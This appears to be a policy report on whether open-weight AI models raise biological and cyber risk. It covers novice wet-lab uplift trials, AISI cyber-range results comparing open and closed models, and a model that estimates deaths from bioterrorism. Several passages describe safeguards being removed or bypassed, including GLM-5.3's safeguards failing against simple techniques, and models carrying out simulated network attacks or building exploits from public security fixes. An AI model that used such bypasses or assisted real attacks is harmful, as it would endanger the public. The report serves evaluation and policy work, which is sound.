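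The organisers accepted only people with no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they probably started somewhat ahead of the general public. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models were closed, but they ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. This makes the trial more relevant to open-weight models, because anyone running one can leave such filters out.

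The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial started, the researchers registered their main measure of success, which was completing all three core tasks. They lowered the success threshold for virus production after the last session, but before they knew who had used a model. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, was one of three funders. The researchers consulted funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

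### What happened to the 153 people

| Task | Internet alone (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture (core) | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 0.192 |
| Handling liquids | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 0.329 |
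| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 0.290 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. For the core tasks it was about three in four, so the result gives no sign that the models helped, and no real sign that they hindered people either. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out in its plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Two more completions in the model group would have put that group ahead.

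The best evidence that models help is in cell culture, where 11 more people succeeded with models than without (P = 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without (P = 0.025). The researchers did not adjust for having tested several tasks, reasoning that each involves a separate skill. The simplest adjustment for four comparisons would have required a P value below 0.0125, and neither result is that low. But the model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, so a modest benefit seems likely.

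These results surprised people who study the subject. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters made predictions before the results were known. Their median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27 per cent with models. The virologists among them were the least accurate, forecasting 30 and 40 per cent, though they might have been expected to know best how hard the work is for a beginner. Models had roughly quadrupled novices' odds of a correct answer on computer-based biology tasks, and most forecasters evidently expected more of that advantage to carry over to the laboratory.

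### How large an effect the trial could have detected

Like the smaller planning trials, this one could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had used pilot simulations to plan for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, or about 14 people compared with 31. A trial with 75 people in each group has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a gap that large, and this chance is called its statistical power.

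The tasks turned out to be much harder than that, and with so few completions the trial could reliably detect only a very large relative effect. The internet group had five completions, so the model group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant. If models had doubled the odds of success, the model group would have had nine or ten completions on average, and the researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. If models had tripled the odds, giving about 13 completions on average, the trial would still have missed the effect more than a quarter of the time.

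The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. As a difference, the upper limit is about seven percentage points, or 70 more successes per 1,000 people who try.

The trial is much better evidence against the effects people had feared. If the forecasters' 27 per cent had been right, about 21 people in the model group would have finished, but only four did. This counts against the idea that an ordinary science student could complete the whole sequence in eight weeks with help from the closed models of mid-2025.

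### Progress through the intermediate steps

Because so few people finished, the researchers also looked at how far each person got. They divided every task except the handling of liquids into steps, and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because the steps of a task come in sequence. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to reappear at every later step.

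The researchers then fitted a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a mild starting assumption, to estimate the probability that access to AI helps people get further. The estimates ranged from 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task. These are probabilities of any positive effect, so even a slight increase in the number of people who asked for the right materials would count. An estimate of 81 per cent leaves almost one chance in five that AI made no difference or held people back.

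After seeing the results, the researchers also decided to pool all five tasks and estimate the size of the effect. This calculation suggests that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

None of this establishes dangerous uplift. The organisers supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and they set separate exercises instead of one continuous project. Someone who gets one step further but then fails still has no virus. However, an attacker could continue beyond eight weeks, and a person who has reached a late step may be more likely to succeed eventually. The intermediate results are a reason to run a longer trial, and they would matter much more if newer models helped people complete the last few steps.

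### What observers saw in the Los Alamos pilot

Watching people use a model reveals more about how it helps or misleads them than completion rates do. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. None had done this kind of work before. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. The task took three days, and people who failed could try once more.

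Three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, against one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 26 per cent of the time. After two attempts, four people with o1 had finished, against three without it. When the laboratory checked the samples, it found the protein in three from the o1 group and two from the other. Experts gave hints to people who got stuck, so these figures don't show what either group could have done without that help.

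The observers' notes are more useful. In earlier sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could speak and see, volunteers kept getting instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. They found the voice and video distracting and went back to reading text. Using o1 seemed to solve the button problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should give up on statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much, and should record in detail what goes wrong at each stage. That detail is valuable, but a government or developer deciding about a release also has to know how often a model makes the difference between failure and success, and a study of ten people is too small to measure that. The pilot also suggested a possible safeguard, that models refuse to explain how to operate specific laboratory equipment.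 But someone could remove that refusal from an open model, as they could its other refusals.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The larger trial also left records, including notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports what a team from SecureBio and RAND found in them. The team concentrated on DNA assembly. Before any laboratory work on this task, participants had to work out on a computer which of the supplied pieces to join and how, and a good model should have been able to help with that.

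The notebooks suggest that a lack of hands-on skill was not the main obstacle for the model group, although the original analysis made it look that way. That analysis counted 56 people in the group as having asked for the right pieces, and only 12 of them, about one in five, completed the task. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces. In total, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on stage, of whom 12 (41 per cent) did.

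If all 60 people who requested materials had started with the right pieces and method, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, compared with 14 in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41 per cent as an upper limit on the success rate. The reanalysis still makes it hard to treat the trial as proof that novices failed because they lacked manual skill, at least for this task.

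Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That inference is reasonable, but it is based on tests of the advice's quality, and novices would still have to act on the advice.

Better advice may also help less than it could if people use the models poorly. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a picture, though pictures might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong with an experiment. During the trial, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them grew more confident that a model would have helped. Yet those who used the models most did not clearly do better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

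### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Better models will remove the obstacle if people fail because of bad advice, but may not help much if people fail because they lack tacit knowledge, which is hard to pass on in writing. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that lacking this kind of skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person.

Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. As evidence that these skills are common,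 they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American universities awarded in 2022. Those graduates had teachers and classmates, however, so the figure doesn't show how many people could learn the same skills alone.

Researchers had thought that people learn cell culture mainly from a mentor, since it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. In the laboratory trial, 42 of 76 novices (55 per cent) managed it with neither a teacher nor a model. The trial's researchers call this much higher than they had anticipated, although their planning figure was 53 per cent. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, so video may convey some of the knowledge that is hard to put in writing.

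In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 2025), Brent and McKelvey make the boldest case against relying on tacit knowledge. They argue that safety assessments rely on it too heavily, which creates a false sense of security. Their evidence is a historical case and a set of conversations with AI models.

The historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. It refutes the claim that nobody without professional training can do such work. But Brent and McKelvey picked a man who succeeded, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and gave up, or what share of determined people would manage it. Chemistry is also an imperfect guide to virology, which requires keeping living cells healthy for weeks. And the attacker, who struck in 2011, had no chatbot. If written sources were enough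 for him, the case suggests that skill is a weaker barrier than many assessments assume, but also that a model would have added less for someone like him. The case would be evidence of uplift only if models help people who would have failed with the same written sources, and it can't show that.

The five people who completed the core tasks using only the internet are better evidence for the point about skill than the Norwegian is. They had no AI model, and their only instruction was safety training and an introduction to AI tools. The trial also recorded the 71 people who failed, so it provides a success rate as well as examples.

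Brent and McKelvey asked three models from 2024 for guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. One was Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and the others were versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Brent and McKelvey judged the instructions accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because no novice followed the instructions. The trial's participants had newer models and often ended up with wrong answers, even on a harmless task.

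Only their warning about assessments holds up. A developer that dismisses a model's high exam score because novices lack hands-on skill is relying on a barrier whose strength nobody has measured well. In the one large trial, the barrier looks weak for cell culture and uncertain for DNA assembly. The results for virus production are harder to interpret, because participants could attempt it only after succeeding with cell culture.

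### Repeating the trial for newer and open models

Neither laboratory trial included an open-weight model, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published by early December. Active Site says it intends to repeat its study. After the forecasters learned the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7 per cent of participants with access to models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 per cent in 2030. The reanalysis came out after they made these predictions and might have raised them.

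A repeat of the same size would also be unable to detect small effects reliably. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as before, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from the 2025 baseline. Easier tasks or a longer trial would also help, since either should raise the number of completions.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a personal commentary for METR (2026) that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a study. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests, such as exams, still give a good indication of the risk. He also wants trials of trained scientists, who may gain more from a model than novices do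 but are harder to recruit and assess.

Righetti's proposal depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, and he says it does not work for releases that cannot be reversed. Publishing a model's weights is such a release, so the developer would need the trial results first or would have to rely on a trial of a closed model with similar abilities. The second option is difficult because the best open models lag the best closed ones by about three months, and the 2025 results appeared six months after the last session. Adding an open model to a trial that is already planned would be fairly cheap, since most of the cost is fixed, but its developer would have to hold back the weights until the trial was over. Reflection's trial of Beam, which gave each participant five hours, is closer to what release schedules have allowed so far.

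## Simulated cyberattacks and the lag of open models behind closed ones

Hacking tests are easier to fit into a release schedule than laboratory trials, because the model can carry out the attack itself. The trial of 153 novices cost $1.9 million, while one simulated attack costs less than $100 in computing once someone has built the network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones.

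### Short tasks and a simulated company network

Each of AISI's short tasks tests one skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Success is easy to check because the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from the system it attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 of these tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Of the rest, 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at every task, and its score is the average success rate.

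A real intrusion takes dozens of such actions in the right order, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that testers can attack safely. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, steal login details, move from machine to machine and finally extract data from a protected database. It normally gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and the main result is the average number of steps it completes.

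TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that averages 16 steps has probably done much less than half of the expert's 20 hours of work. No model finished the attack until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

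### How AISI calculates the lag

AISI calculates the lag by finding the closed model whose results an open model matches and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released on 16 June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Clark puts that gap at 4.3 months in *Import AI 465*. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

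That estimate describes the best open model, and others may be further behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro lagged by five months on the short tasks. But on the range called The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model for hacking even when it was new. By AISI's method, V4-Pro's lag on that range was therefore more than seven months. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a skill or can't sustain a long plan.

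The precision of a lag estimate depends on how precisely the open and closed models' scores can be compared. If the best closed score rises by five points a month and an open model's score could be ten points too high or too low, the estimated lag could be off by two months in either direction. The lag is also smallest on the day an open model is released, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

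The same lag in months can mean a larger or smaller difference in ability, depending on how fast models improve. Lyptus Research, in a study reported by The Decoder, measured models by the length of the hacking tasks they could complete, in hours of human work. This length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were also about 5.7 months behind the best closed ones, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long. If the length for closed models doubled twice as often, open models with the same lag could handle tasks only a quarter as long.

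AISI also compared costs, using the developers' advertised prices. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both models always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could make about 70 attempts at The Last Ones with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help against many easy targets, but they would help little if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

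### Why estimates of the lag differ

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines several benchmarks into a single scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, raising an even chance to about 91 per cent. On this scale, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, the same match AISI found using its short tasks. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is for a newer model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch's own cyber index.

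| Tester | Open model | What the test measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4.3 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | A long attack on a simulated network | Nearly 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several pooled benchmarks | About 4 |
| Lyptus Research | Open models as a group | Length of task completed | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 |

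Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of skills to test. Z.AI's own results for GLM-5.3, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show no lag behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 in finding software flaws but a substantial one in exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78. The lag measured by an index that pools both skills therefore depends on how much of each it includes.

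Results also depend on the token limit. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of tasks OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. A low limit could therefore understate a closed model's lead or an open model's ability. To check for this, AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. Each open model still matched the same closed models.

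Open models also seem to be further behind closed ones in hacking than they usually are. Epoch AI put their lag in general ability at four months in May, compared with six to seven months for cyber ability in October.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

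These results give two different lags. Kimi K3's average, the better guide to overall ability, was just above that of Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. Finishing the attack at least once is a better guide to what a persistent attacker might achieve, and on that measure the closed model to compare it with is Mythos Preview, which was only a little over three months older.

One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate were 10 per cent, an attacker who tried 20 similar networks would have about an 88 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Real networks differ, but criminals can often choose their victims, so a model that usually fails may still be useful to them.

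Kimi K3 did much worse at building exploits. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for each stage they reach, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but never reached the final stage, which the best closed models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 still completed the network attack once because the simulated network has easier weaknesses than a modern browser.

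The Decoder suggested that distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 trailed by so much on exploits. That is plausible, since developers of closed models try to block answers containing working exploits, which would leave few examples to train on. If this explanation is right, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of this skill to open ones.

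Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or network attacks. CAISI had seen a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which refused most of 30 requests with a stated malicious purpose but never refused during ten exploit-building tasks without one.

The two agencies called their assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. AISI said it would test the model on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public, but it does not seem to have published that fuller assessment. Its December results are for the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

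### Harder networks and Kimi K3.1 Pro

By then the older tests had become too easy for the best closed models. OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, then built a version with more recent flaws because the original ones might have been in the model's training data. A test can no longer measure a closed model's lead once that model reaches the maximum score. AISI built three harder ranges and used them to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Faisal (2026) gives the details in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

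| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with antivirus software on every machine | Finished 3 of 10 runs, averaging step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10 runs, averaging step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced: a better-protected version that the model attacks from outside | Finished 1 of 10 runs | Finished none, reaching step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy: a secured network with no planted weaknesses | Finished none of 12 runs | Finished none of 12 runs |

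Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held. Kimi's weights did not come out until November, so attackers who wanted their own copy had to wait a little longer. In July, AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. On these ranges, open models did repeat them, after roughly the usual lag.

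There were too few runs to tell which of the two models is better, and chance could hide a modest gap. AISI also did not test exploit development, so it is unclear how far Moonshot succeeded in weakening that ability before release. The model could still complete network attacks on the ranges. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each success cost about $42 and that the model refused none of the tasks.

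### What the simulations leave out

None of AISI's ranges has a defender to investigate alerts or disconnect infected machines, and the model is not penalised for actions likely to be detected. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested how much this matters by adding AI defenders to several simulated networks. Attackers' success rates fell from 41–100 per cent to 0–55 per cent. In one scenario the defender, Claude Opus 4.6, kept the attacker out of all 15 computers, while in another it cut the number compromised by 45 per cent. Many organisations, however, have no defender this capable monitoring their networks.

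Most ranges also contain a route that the designers know will work, whereas a real attacker may find none in a well-run network. On The Last Ones and the basic version of Doing Life, the model starts inside the network, so these ranges don't test whether it can break in. Kimi K3.1 Pro's one success on Doing Life Advanced is therefore important, although that range still had a deliberately vulnerable website. UK AISI and CAISI drew a suitably narrow conclusion about Kimi K3, judging that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it access.

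The Kimi K3 assessment makes open and closed models look more alike than they are for an ordinary attacker. The testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, such as filters, to measure the most the models could do. That is the right way to compare capability, but an ordinary attacker gets a closed model with those safeguards on. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but CAISI's finding about GLM-5.2 is consistent with their result.

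The open models may also be more capable than their scores indicate. AISI made no special effort to bring out their best performance in July, and an attacker could train a copy specifically for hacking. Evidence of how often attackers do any of this has to come from case reports. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions one such report, of open-source AI agents in an attack on Taiwan's government.

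### Whether the lag gives defenders time to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before an open model gives everyone the same abilities. NTIA had hoped that a similar interval would give officials time to make rules, but the preparation AISI describes depends on software makers and network owners. They have to get the closed model early, repair the weaknesses they find with it and install the repairs before the lag ends.

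Defenders have made some use of the time. Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to trusted partners, and Fasano and colleagues report that these partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. After getting access, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to better models and better ways of directing them.

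Neither count measures how many flaws remain. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August, it also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. If most of these were new, many flaws remained unrepaired after four months of work with Mythos Preview. The list shows that defenders can use open models too.

Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox fix before the update reaches users, and the fix can reveal the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to build attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Just loading a web page could have let an attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords. Three months earlier, Kimi K3 had failed to achieve full code execution in any of its 41 browser tasks, although the browser and the test were different.

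A head start of several months does not protect users who have yet to install a fix, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw as soon as it is published. A company that uses a closed model to repair hundreds of flaws gives attackers hundreds of new clues, and has to deliver updates faster than before. Suppose open models lag by five months and a software maker needs two months to find and repair a flaw. A firm that installs the update within a month is protected two months before the open model comes out, but a hospital that takes six months is vulnerable for three months after the release.

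The argument also depends on attackers being unable to use closed models in the meantime. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that sceptics cite the absence of a catastrophe after its launch. This is some evidence that capability alone does not cause disaster, but the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if an equally capable open model were released.

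Uren (2026) is right that restrictions on closed models can only postpone the problem. But he went too far when he argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models' progress had made the debate about restricting closed ones irrelevant. The restrictions on Mythos Preview gave defenders some extra months, in which they repaired real flaws.

Preparation that doesn't depend on fixing particular flaws should last longer. Both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed against Zero Energy, which suggests that careful security still kept out the best open model in December 2026. But the week before, AISI had reported that OpenAI's closed models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to gain the abilities of today's closed models during 2027. If the lag stays at four to seven months from that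 early December report, open models would be able to break into Zero Energy between April and July 2027.

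## Risk models and expert forecasts of deaths from AI-assisted attacks

To estimate how many people might die in attacks assisted by an open model, an analyst needs a threat model as well as test scores. A virology score or a step count on a cyber range doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die if one succeeded. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to harm.

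### From a success rate to a number of deaths

The basic formula for expected deaths per year is *N* × *p* × *D*, where *N* is the number of people who attempt an attack each year, *p* is the chance that each one succeeds, and *D* is the average number of deaths from a successful attack. For example, if ten people tried each year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack killed 1,000 people on average, the expected number of deaths would be 100 a year. This is a long-run average, and about nine years in ten would pass without a death.

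A model that raises *p* from *b* to *m* adds *N* × (*m* − *b*) × *D* deaths a year. If *m* − *b* is three percentage points and ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill ten people, the model adds three deaths a year. If one person a year attempts an attack that would kill 100,000, it adds 3,000. Two analysts who agree on every test result can therefore differ by a factor of 1,000 in their estimates of deaths, because they assume different values of *N* and *D*.

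A model might also raise *N*, which trials with volunteers can't measure.

### A lone attacker and an epidemic

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial of 153 novices, had earlier made such a calculation for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research group. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers a scenario in which one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose these attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. He leaves out states, larger groups and agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, so he regards the result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological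 risk.

His formula has six inputs. Where the table gives three figures, they are for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else.

| Input | Without AI help | With AI help | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Same | High |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% | Low |
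| Share of those who would get past practical obstacles and the police | 67% / 33% / 33% | Same | Medium |
| Number per million of those who would try in a given year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 | Low |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Same | Low |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | Same | High |

His summary labels the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but his totals make sense only if it is the share who would not be.

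The risk model accounts for AI help through two hypothetical trial results. In one, AI models add ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the other, AI models enable graduates to write an attack plan that expert judges score at 7 out of 9, a score that no plan reached in RAND's 2024 study. Neither result had occurred when the trial of novices ended.

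If both results occurred and nobody took further precautions, Righetti estimates that the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, which he notes would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, the figure could reach 50,000 deaths a year. His scenario does not distinguish open models from closed ones, but the assumption of no further precautions fits an open model better, because its developer cannot add safeguards later.

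The ranges around these figures are wide. With AI help, the 90 per cent range for the chance of an epidemic runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, and the range for deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Righetti produced these ranges with a simulation that repeatedly draws each input at random from its plausible range. The headline figures are the medians of the simulated results, so multiplying the table's figures by hand gives somewhat higher totals.

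The median is an odd choice for expected deaths, because the term normally means the average, which a few very bad outcomes pull up. If the simulated results follow a lognormal curve, as products of many uncertain quantities usually do, the average with AI help would be roughly 40,000 to 80,000 deaths a year, compared with the median of 14,000. A government comparing this risk with others should probably use the average.

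Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the work and supplied their own inputs. Their median estimates were a little lower, at 0.6 per cent and 8,000 deaths a year with AI help. This agreement only weakly supports his estimates, because the reviewers had read his report and used his formula.

### The number of people who would try

In Righetti's model, AI help multiplies the number of people able to carry out such an attack by 11, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic by only seven. The chance rises less because most of the additional people are graduates without doctorates or people without science degrees, and Righetti assumes that they are much less likely to try than biologists with doctorates.

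Even the sevenfold increase depends partly on how many people attempt an attack, which no capability test measures. In the table, AI help doubles the rate at which people without doctorates try. Multiplying the central figures gives a rise in the chance of an epidemic from 0.17 to 1.4 per cent, but only to 0.8 per cent if the rate of trying stays the same. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from the assumption that more people would try, and the rest from the assumption that more could succeed. On the other hand, the table leaves the share who get past practical obstacles unchanged, although better attack plans ought to raise it. Correcting only one of these assumptions could move the estimate in either direction.

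The share who would try is also one of the main sources of uncertainty. The high estimate of the number of able people is about 18 times the low one. Including the share who try and the chance that a release spreads widens this range to 70-fold, and most of the widening must come from the share who try, because the chance of spread has only a fourfold range. The range for deaths per epidemic is wider still, from 100,000 to 10 million, but those estimates can draw on the record of natural pandemics. There is no similar record of people who wanted to start one, though Righetti thinks security agencies may have private data.

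The table below changes only the share who would try, in every group and in both scenarios.

| Share who would try | Deaths a year without AI help | Deaths a year with AI help | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the original estimate | 200 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Original estimate | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Ten times the original estimate | 20,000 | 140,000 | 120,000 |

AI help multiplies deaths by seven in every row, but the number of added deaths varies a hundredfold between rows. Better uplift trials would improve the estimate of the ratio, but they would do very little to show which row is closest to the truth, which also matters when deciding whether to publish a model.

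How long attackers persist also matters. Righetti assumes that about half of them give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in a month, about 32 per cent would last three months and 8 per cent a year. He drew on case studies of terrorists and a survey, then checked the pattern against research on diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. That research is a poor guide to how people planning mass murder behave, as he more or less concedes. But it is sensible to infer that a model that only helps people who have already worked for a year would make little difference, because few attackers would get that far.

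### Greenblatt's estimate for open models

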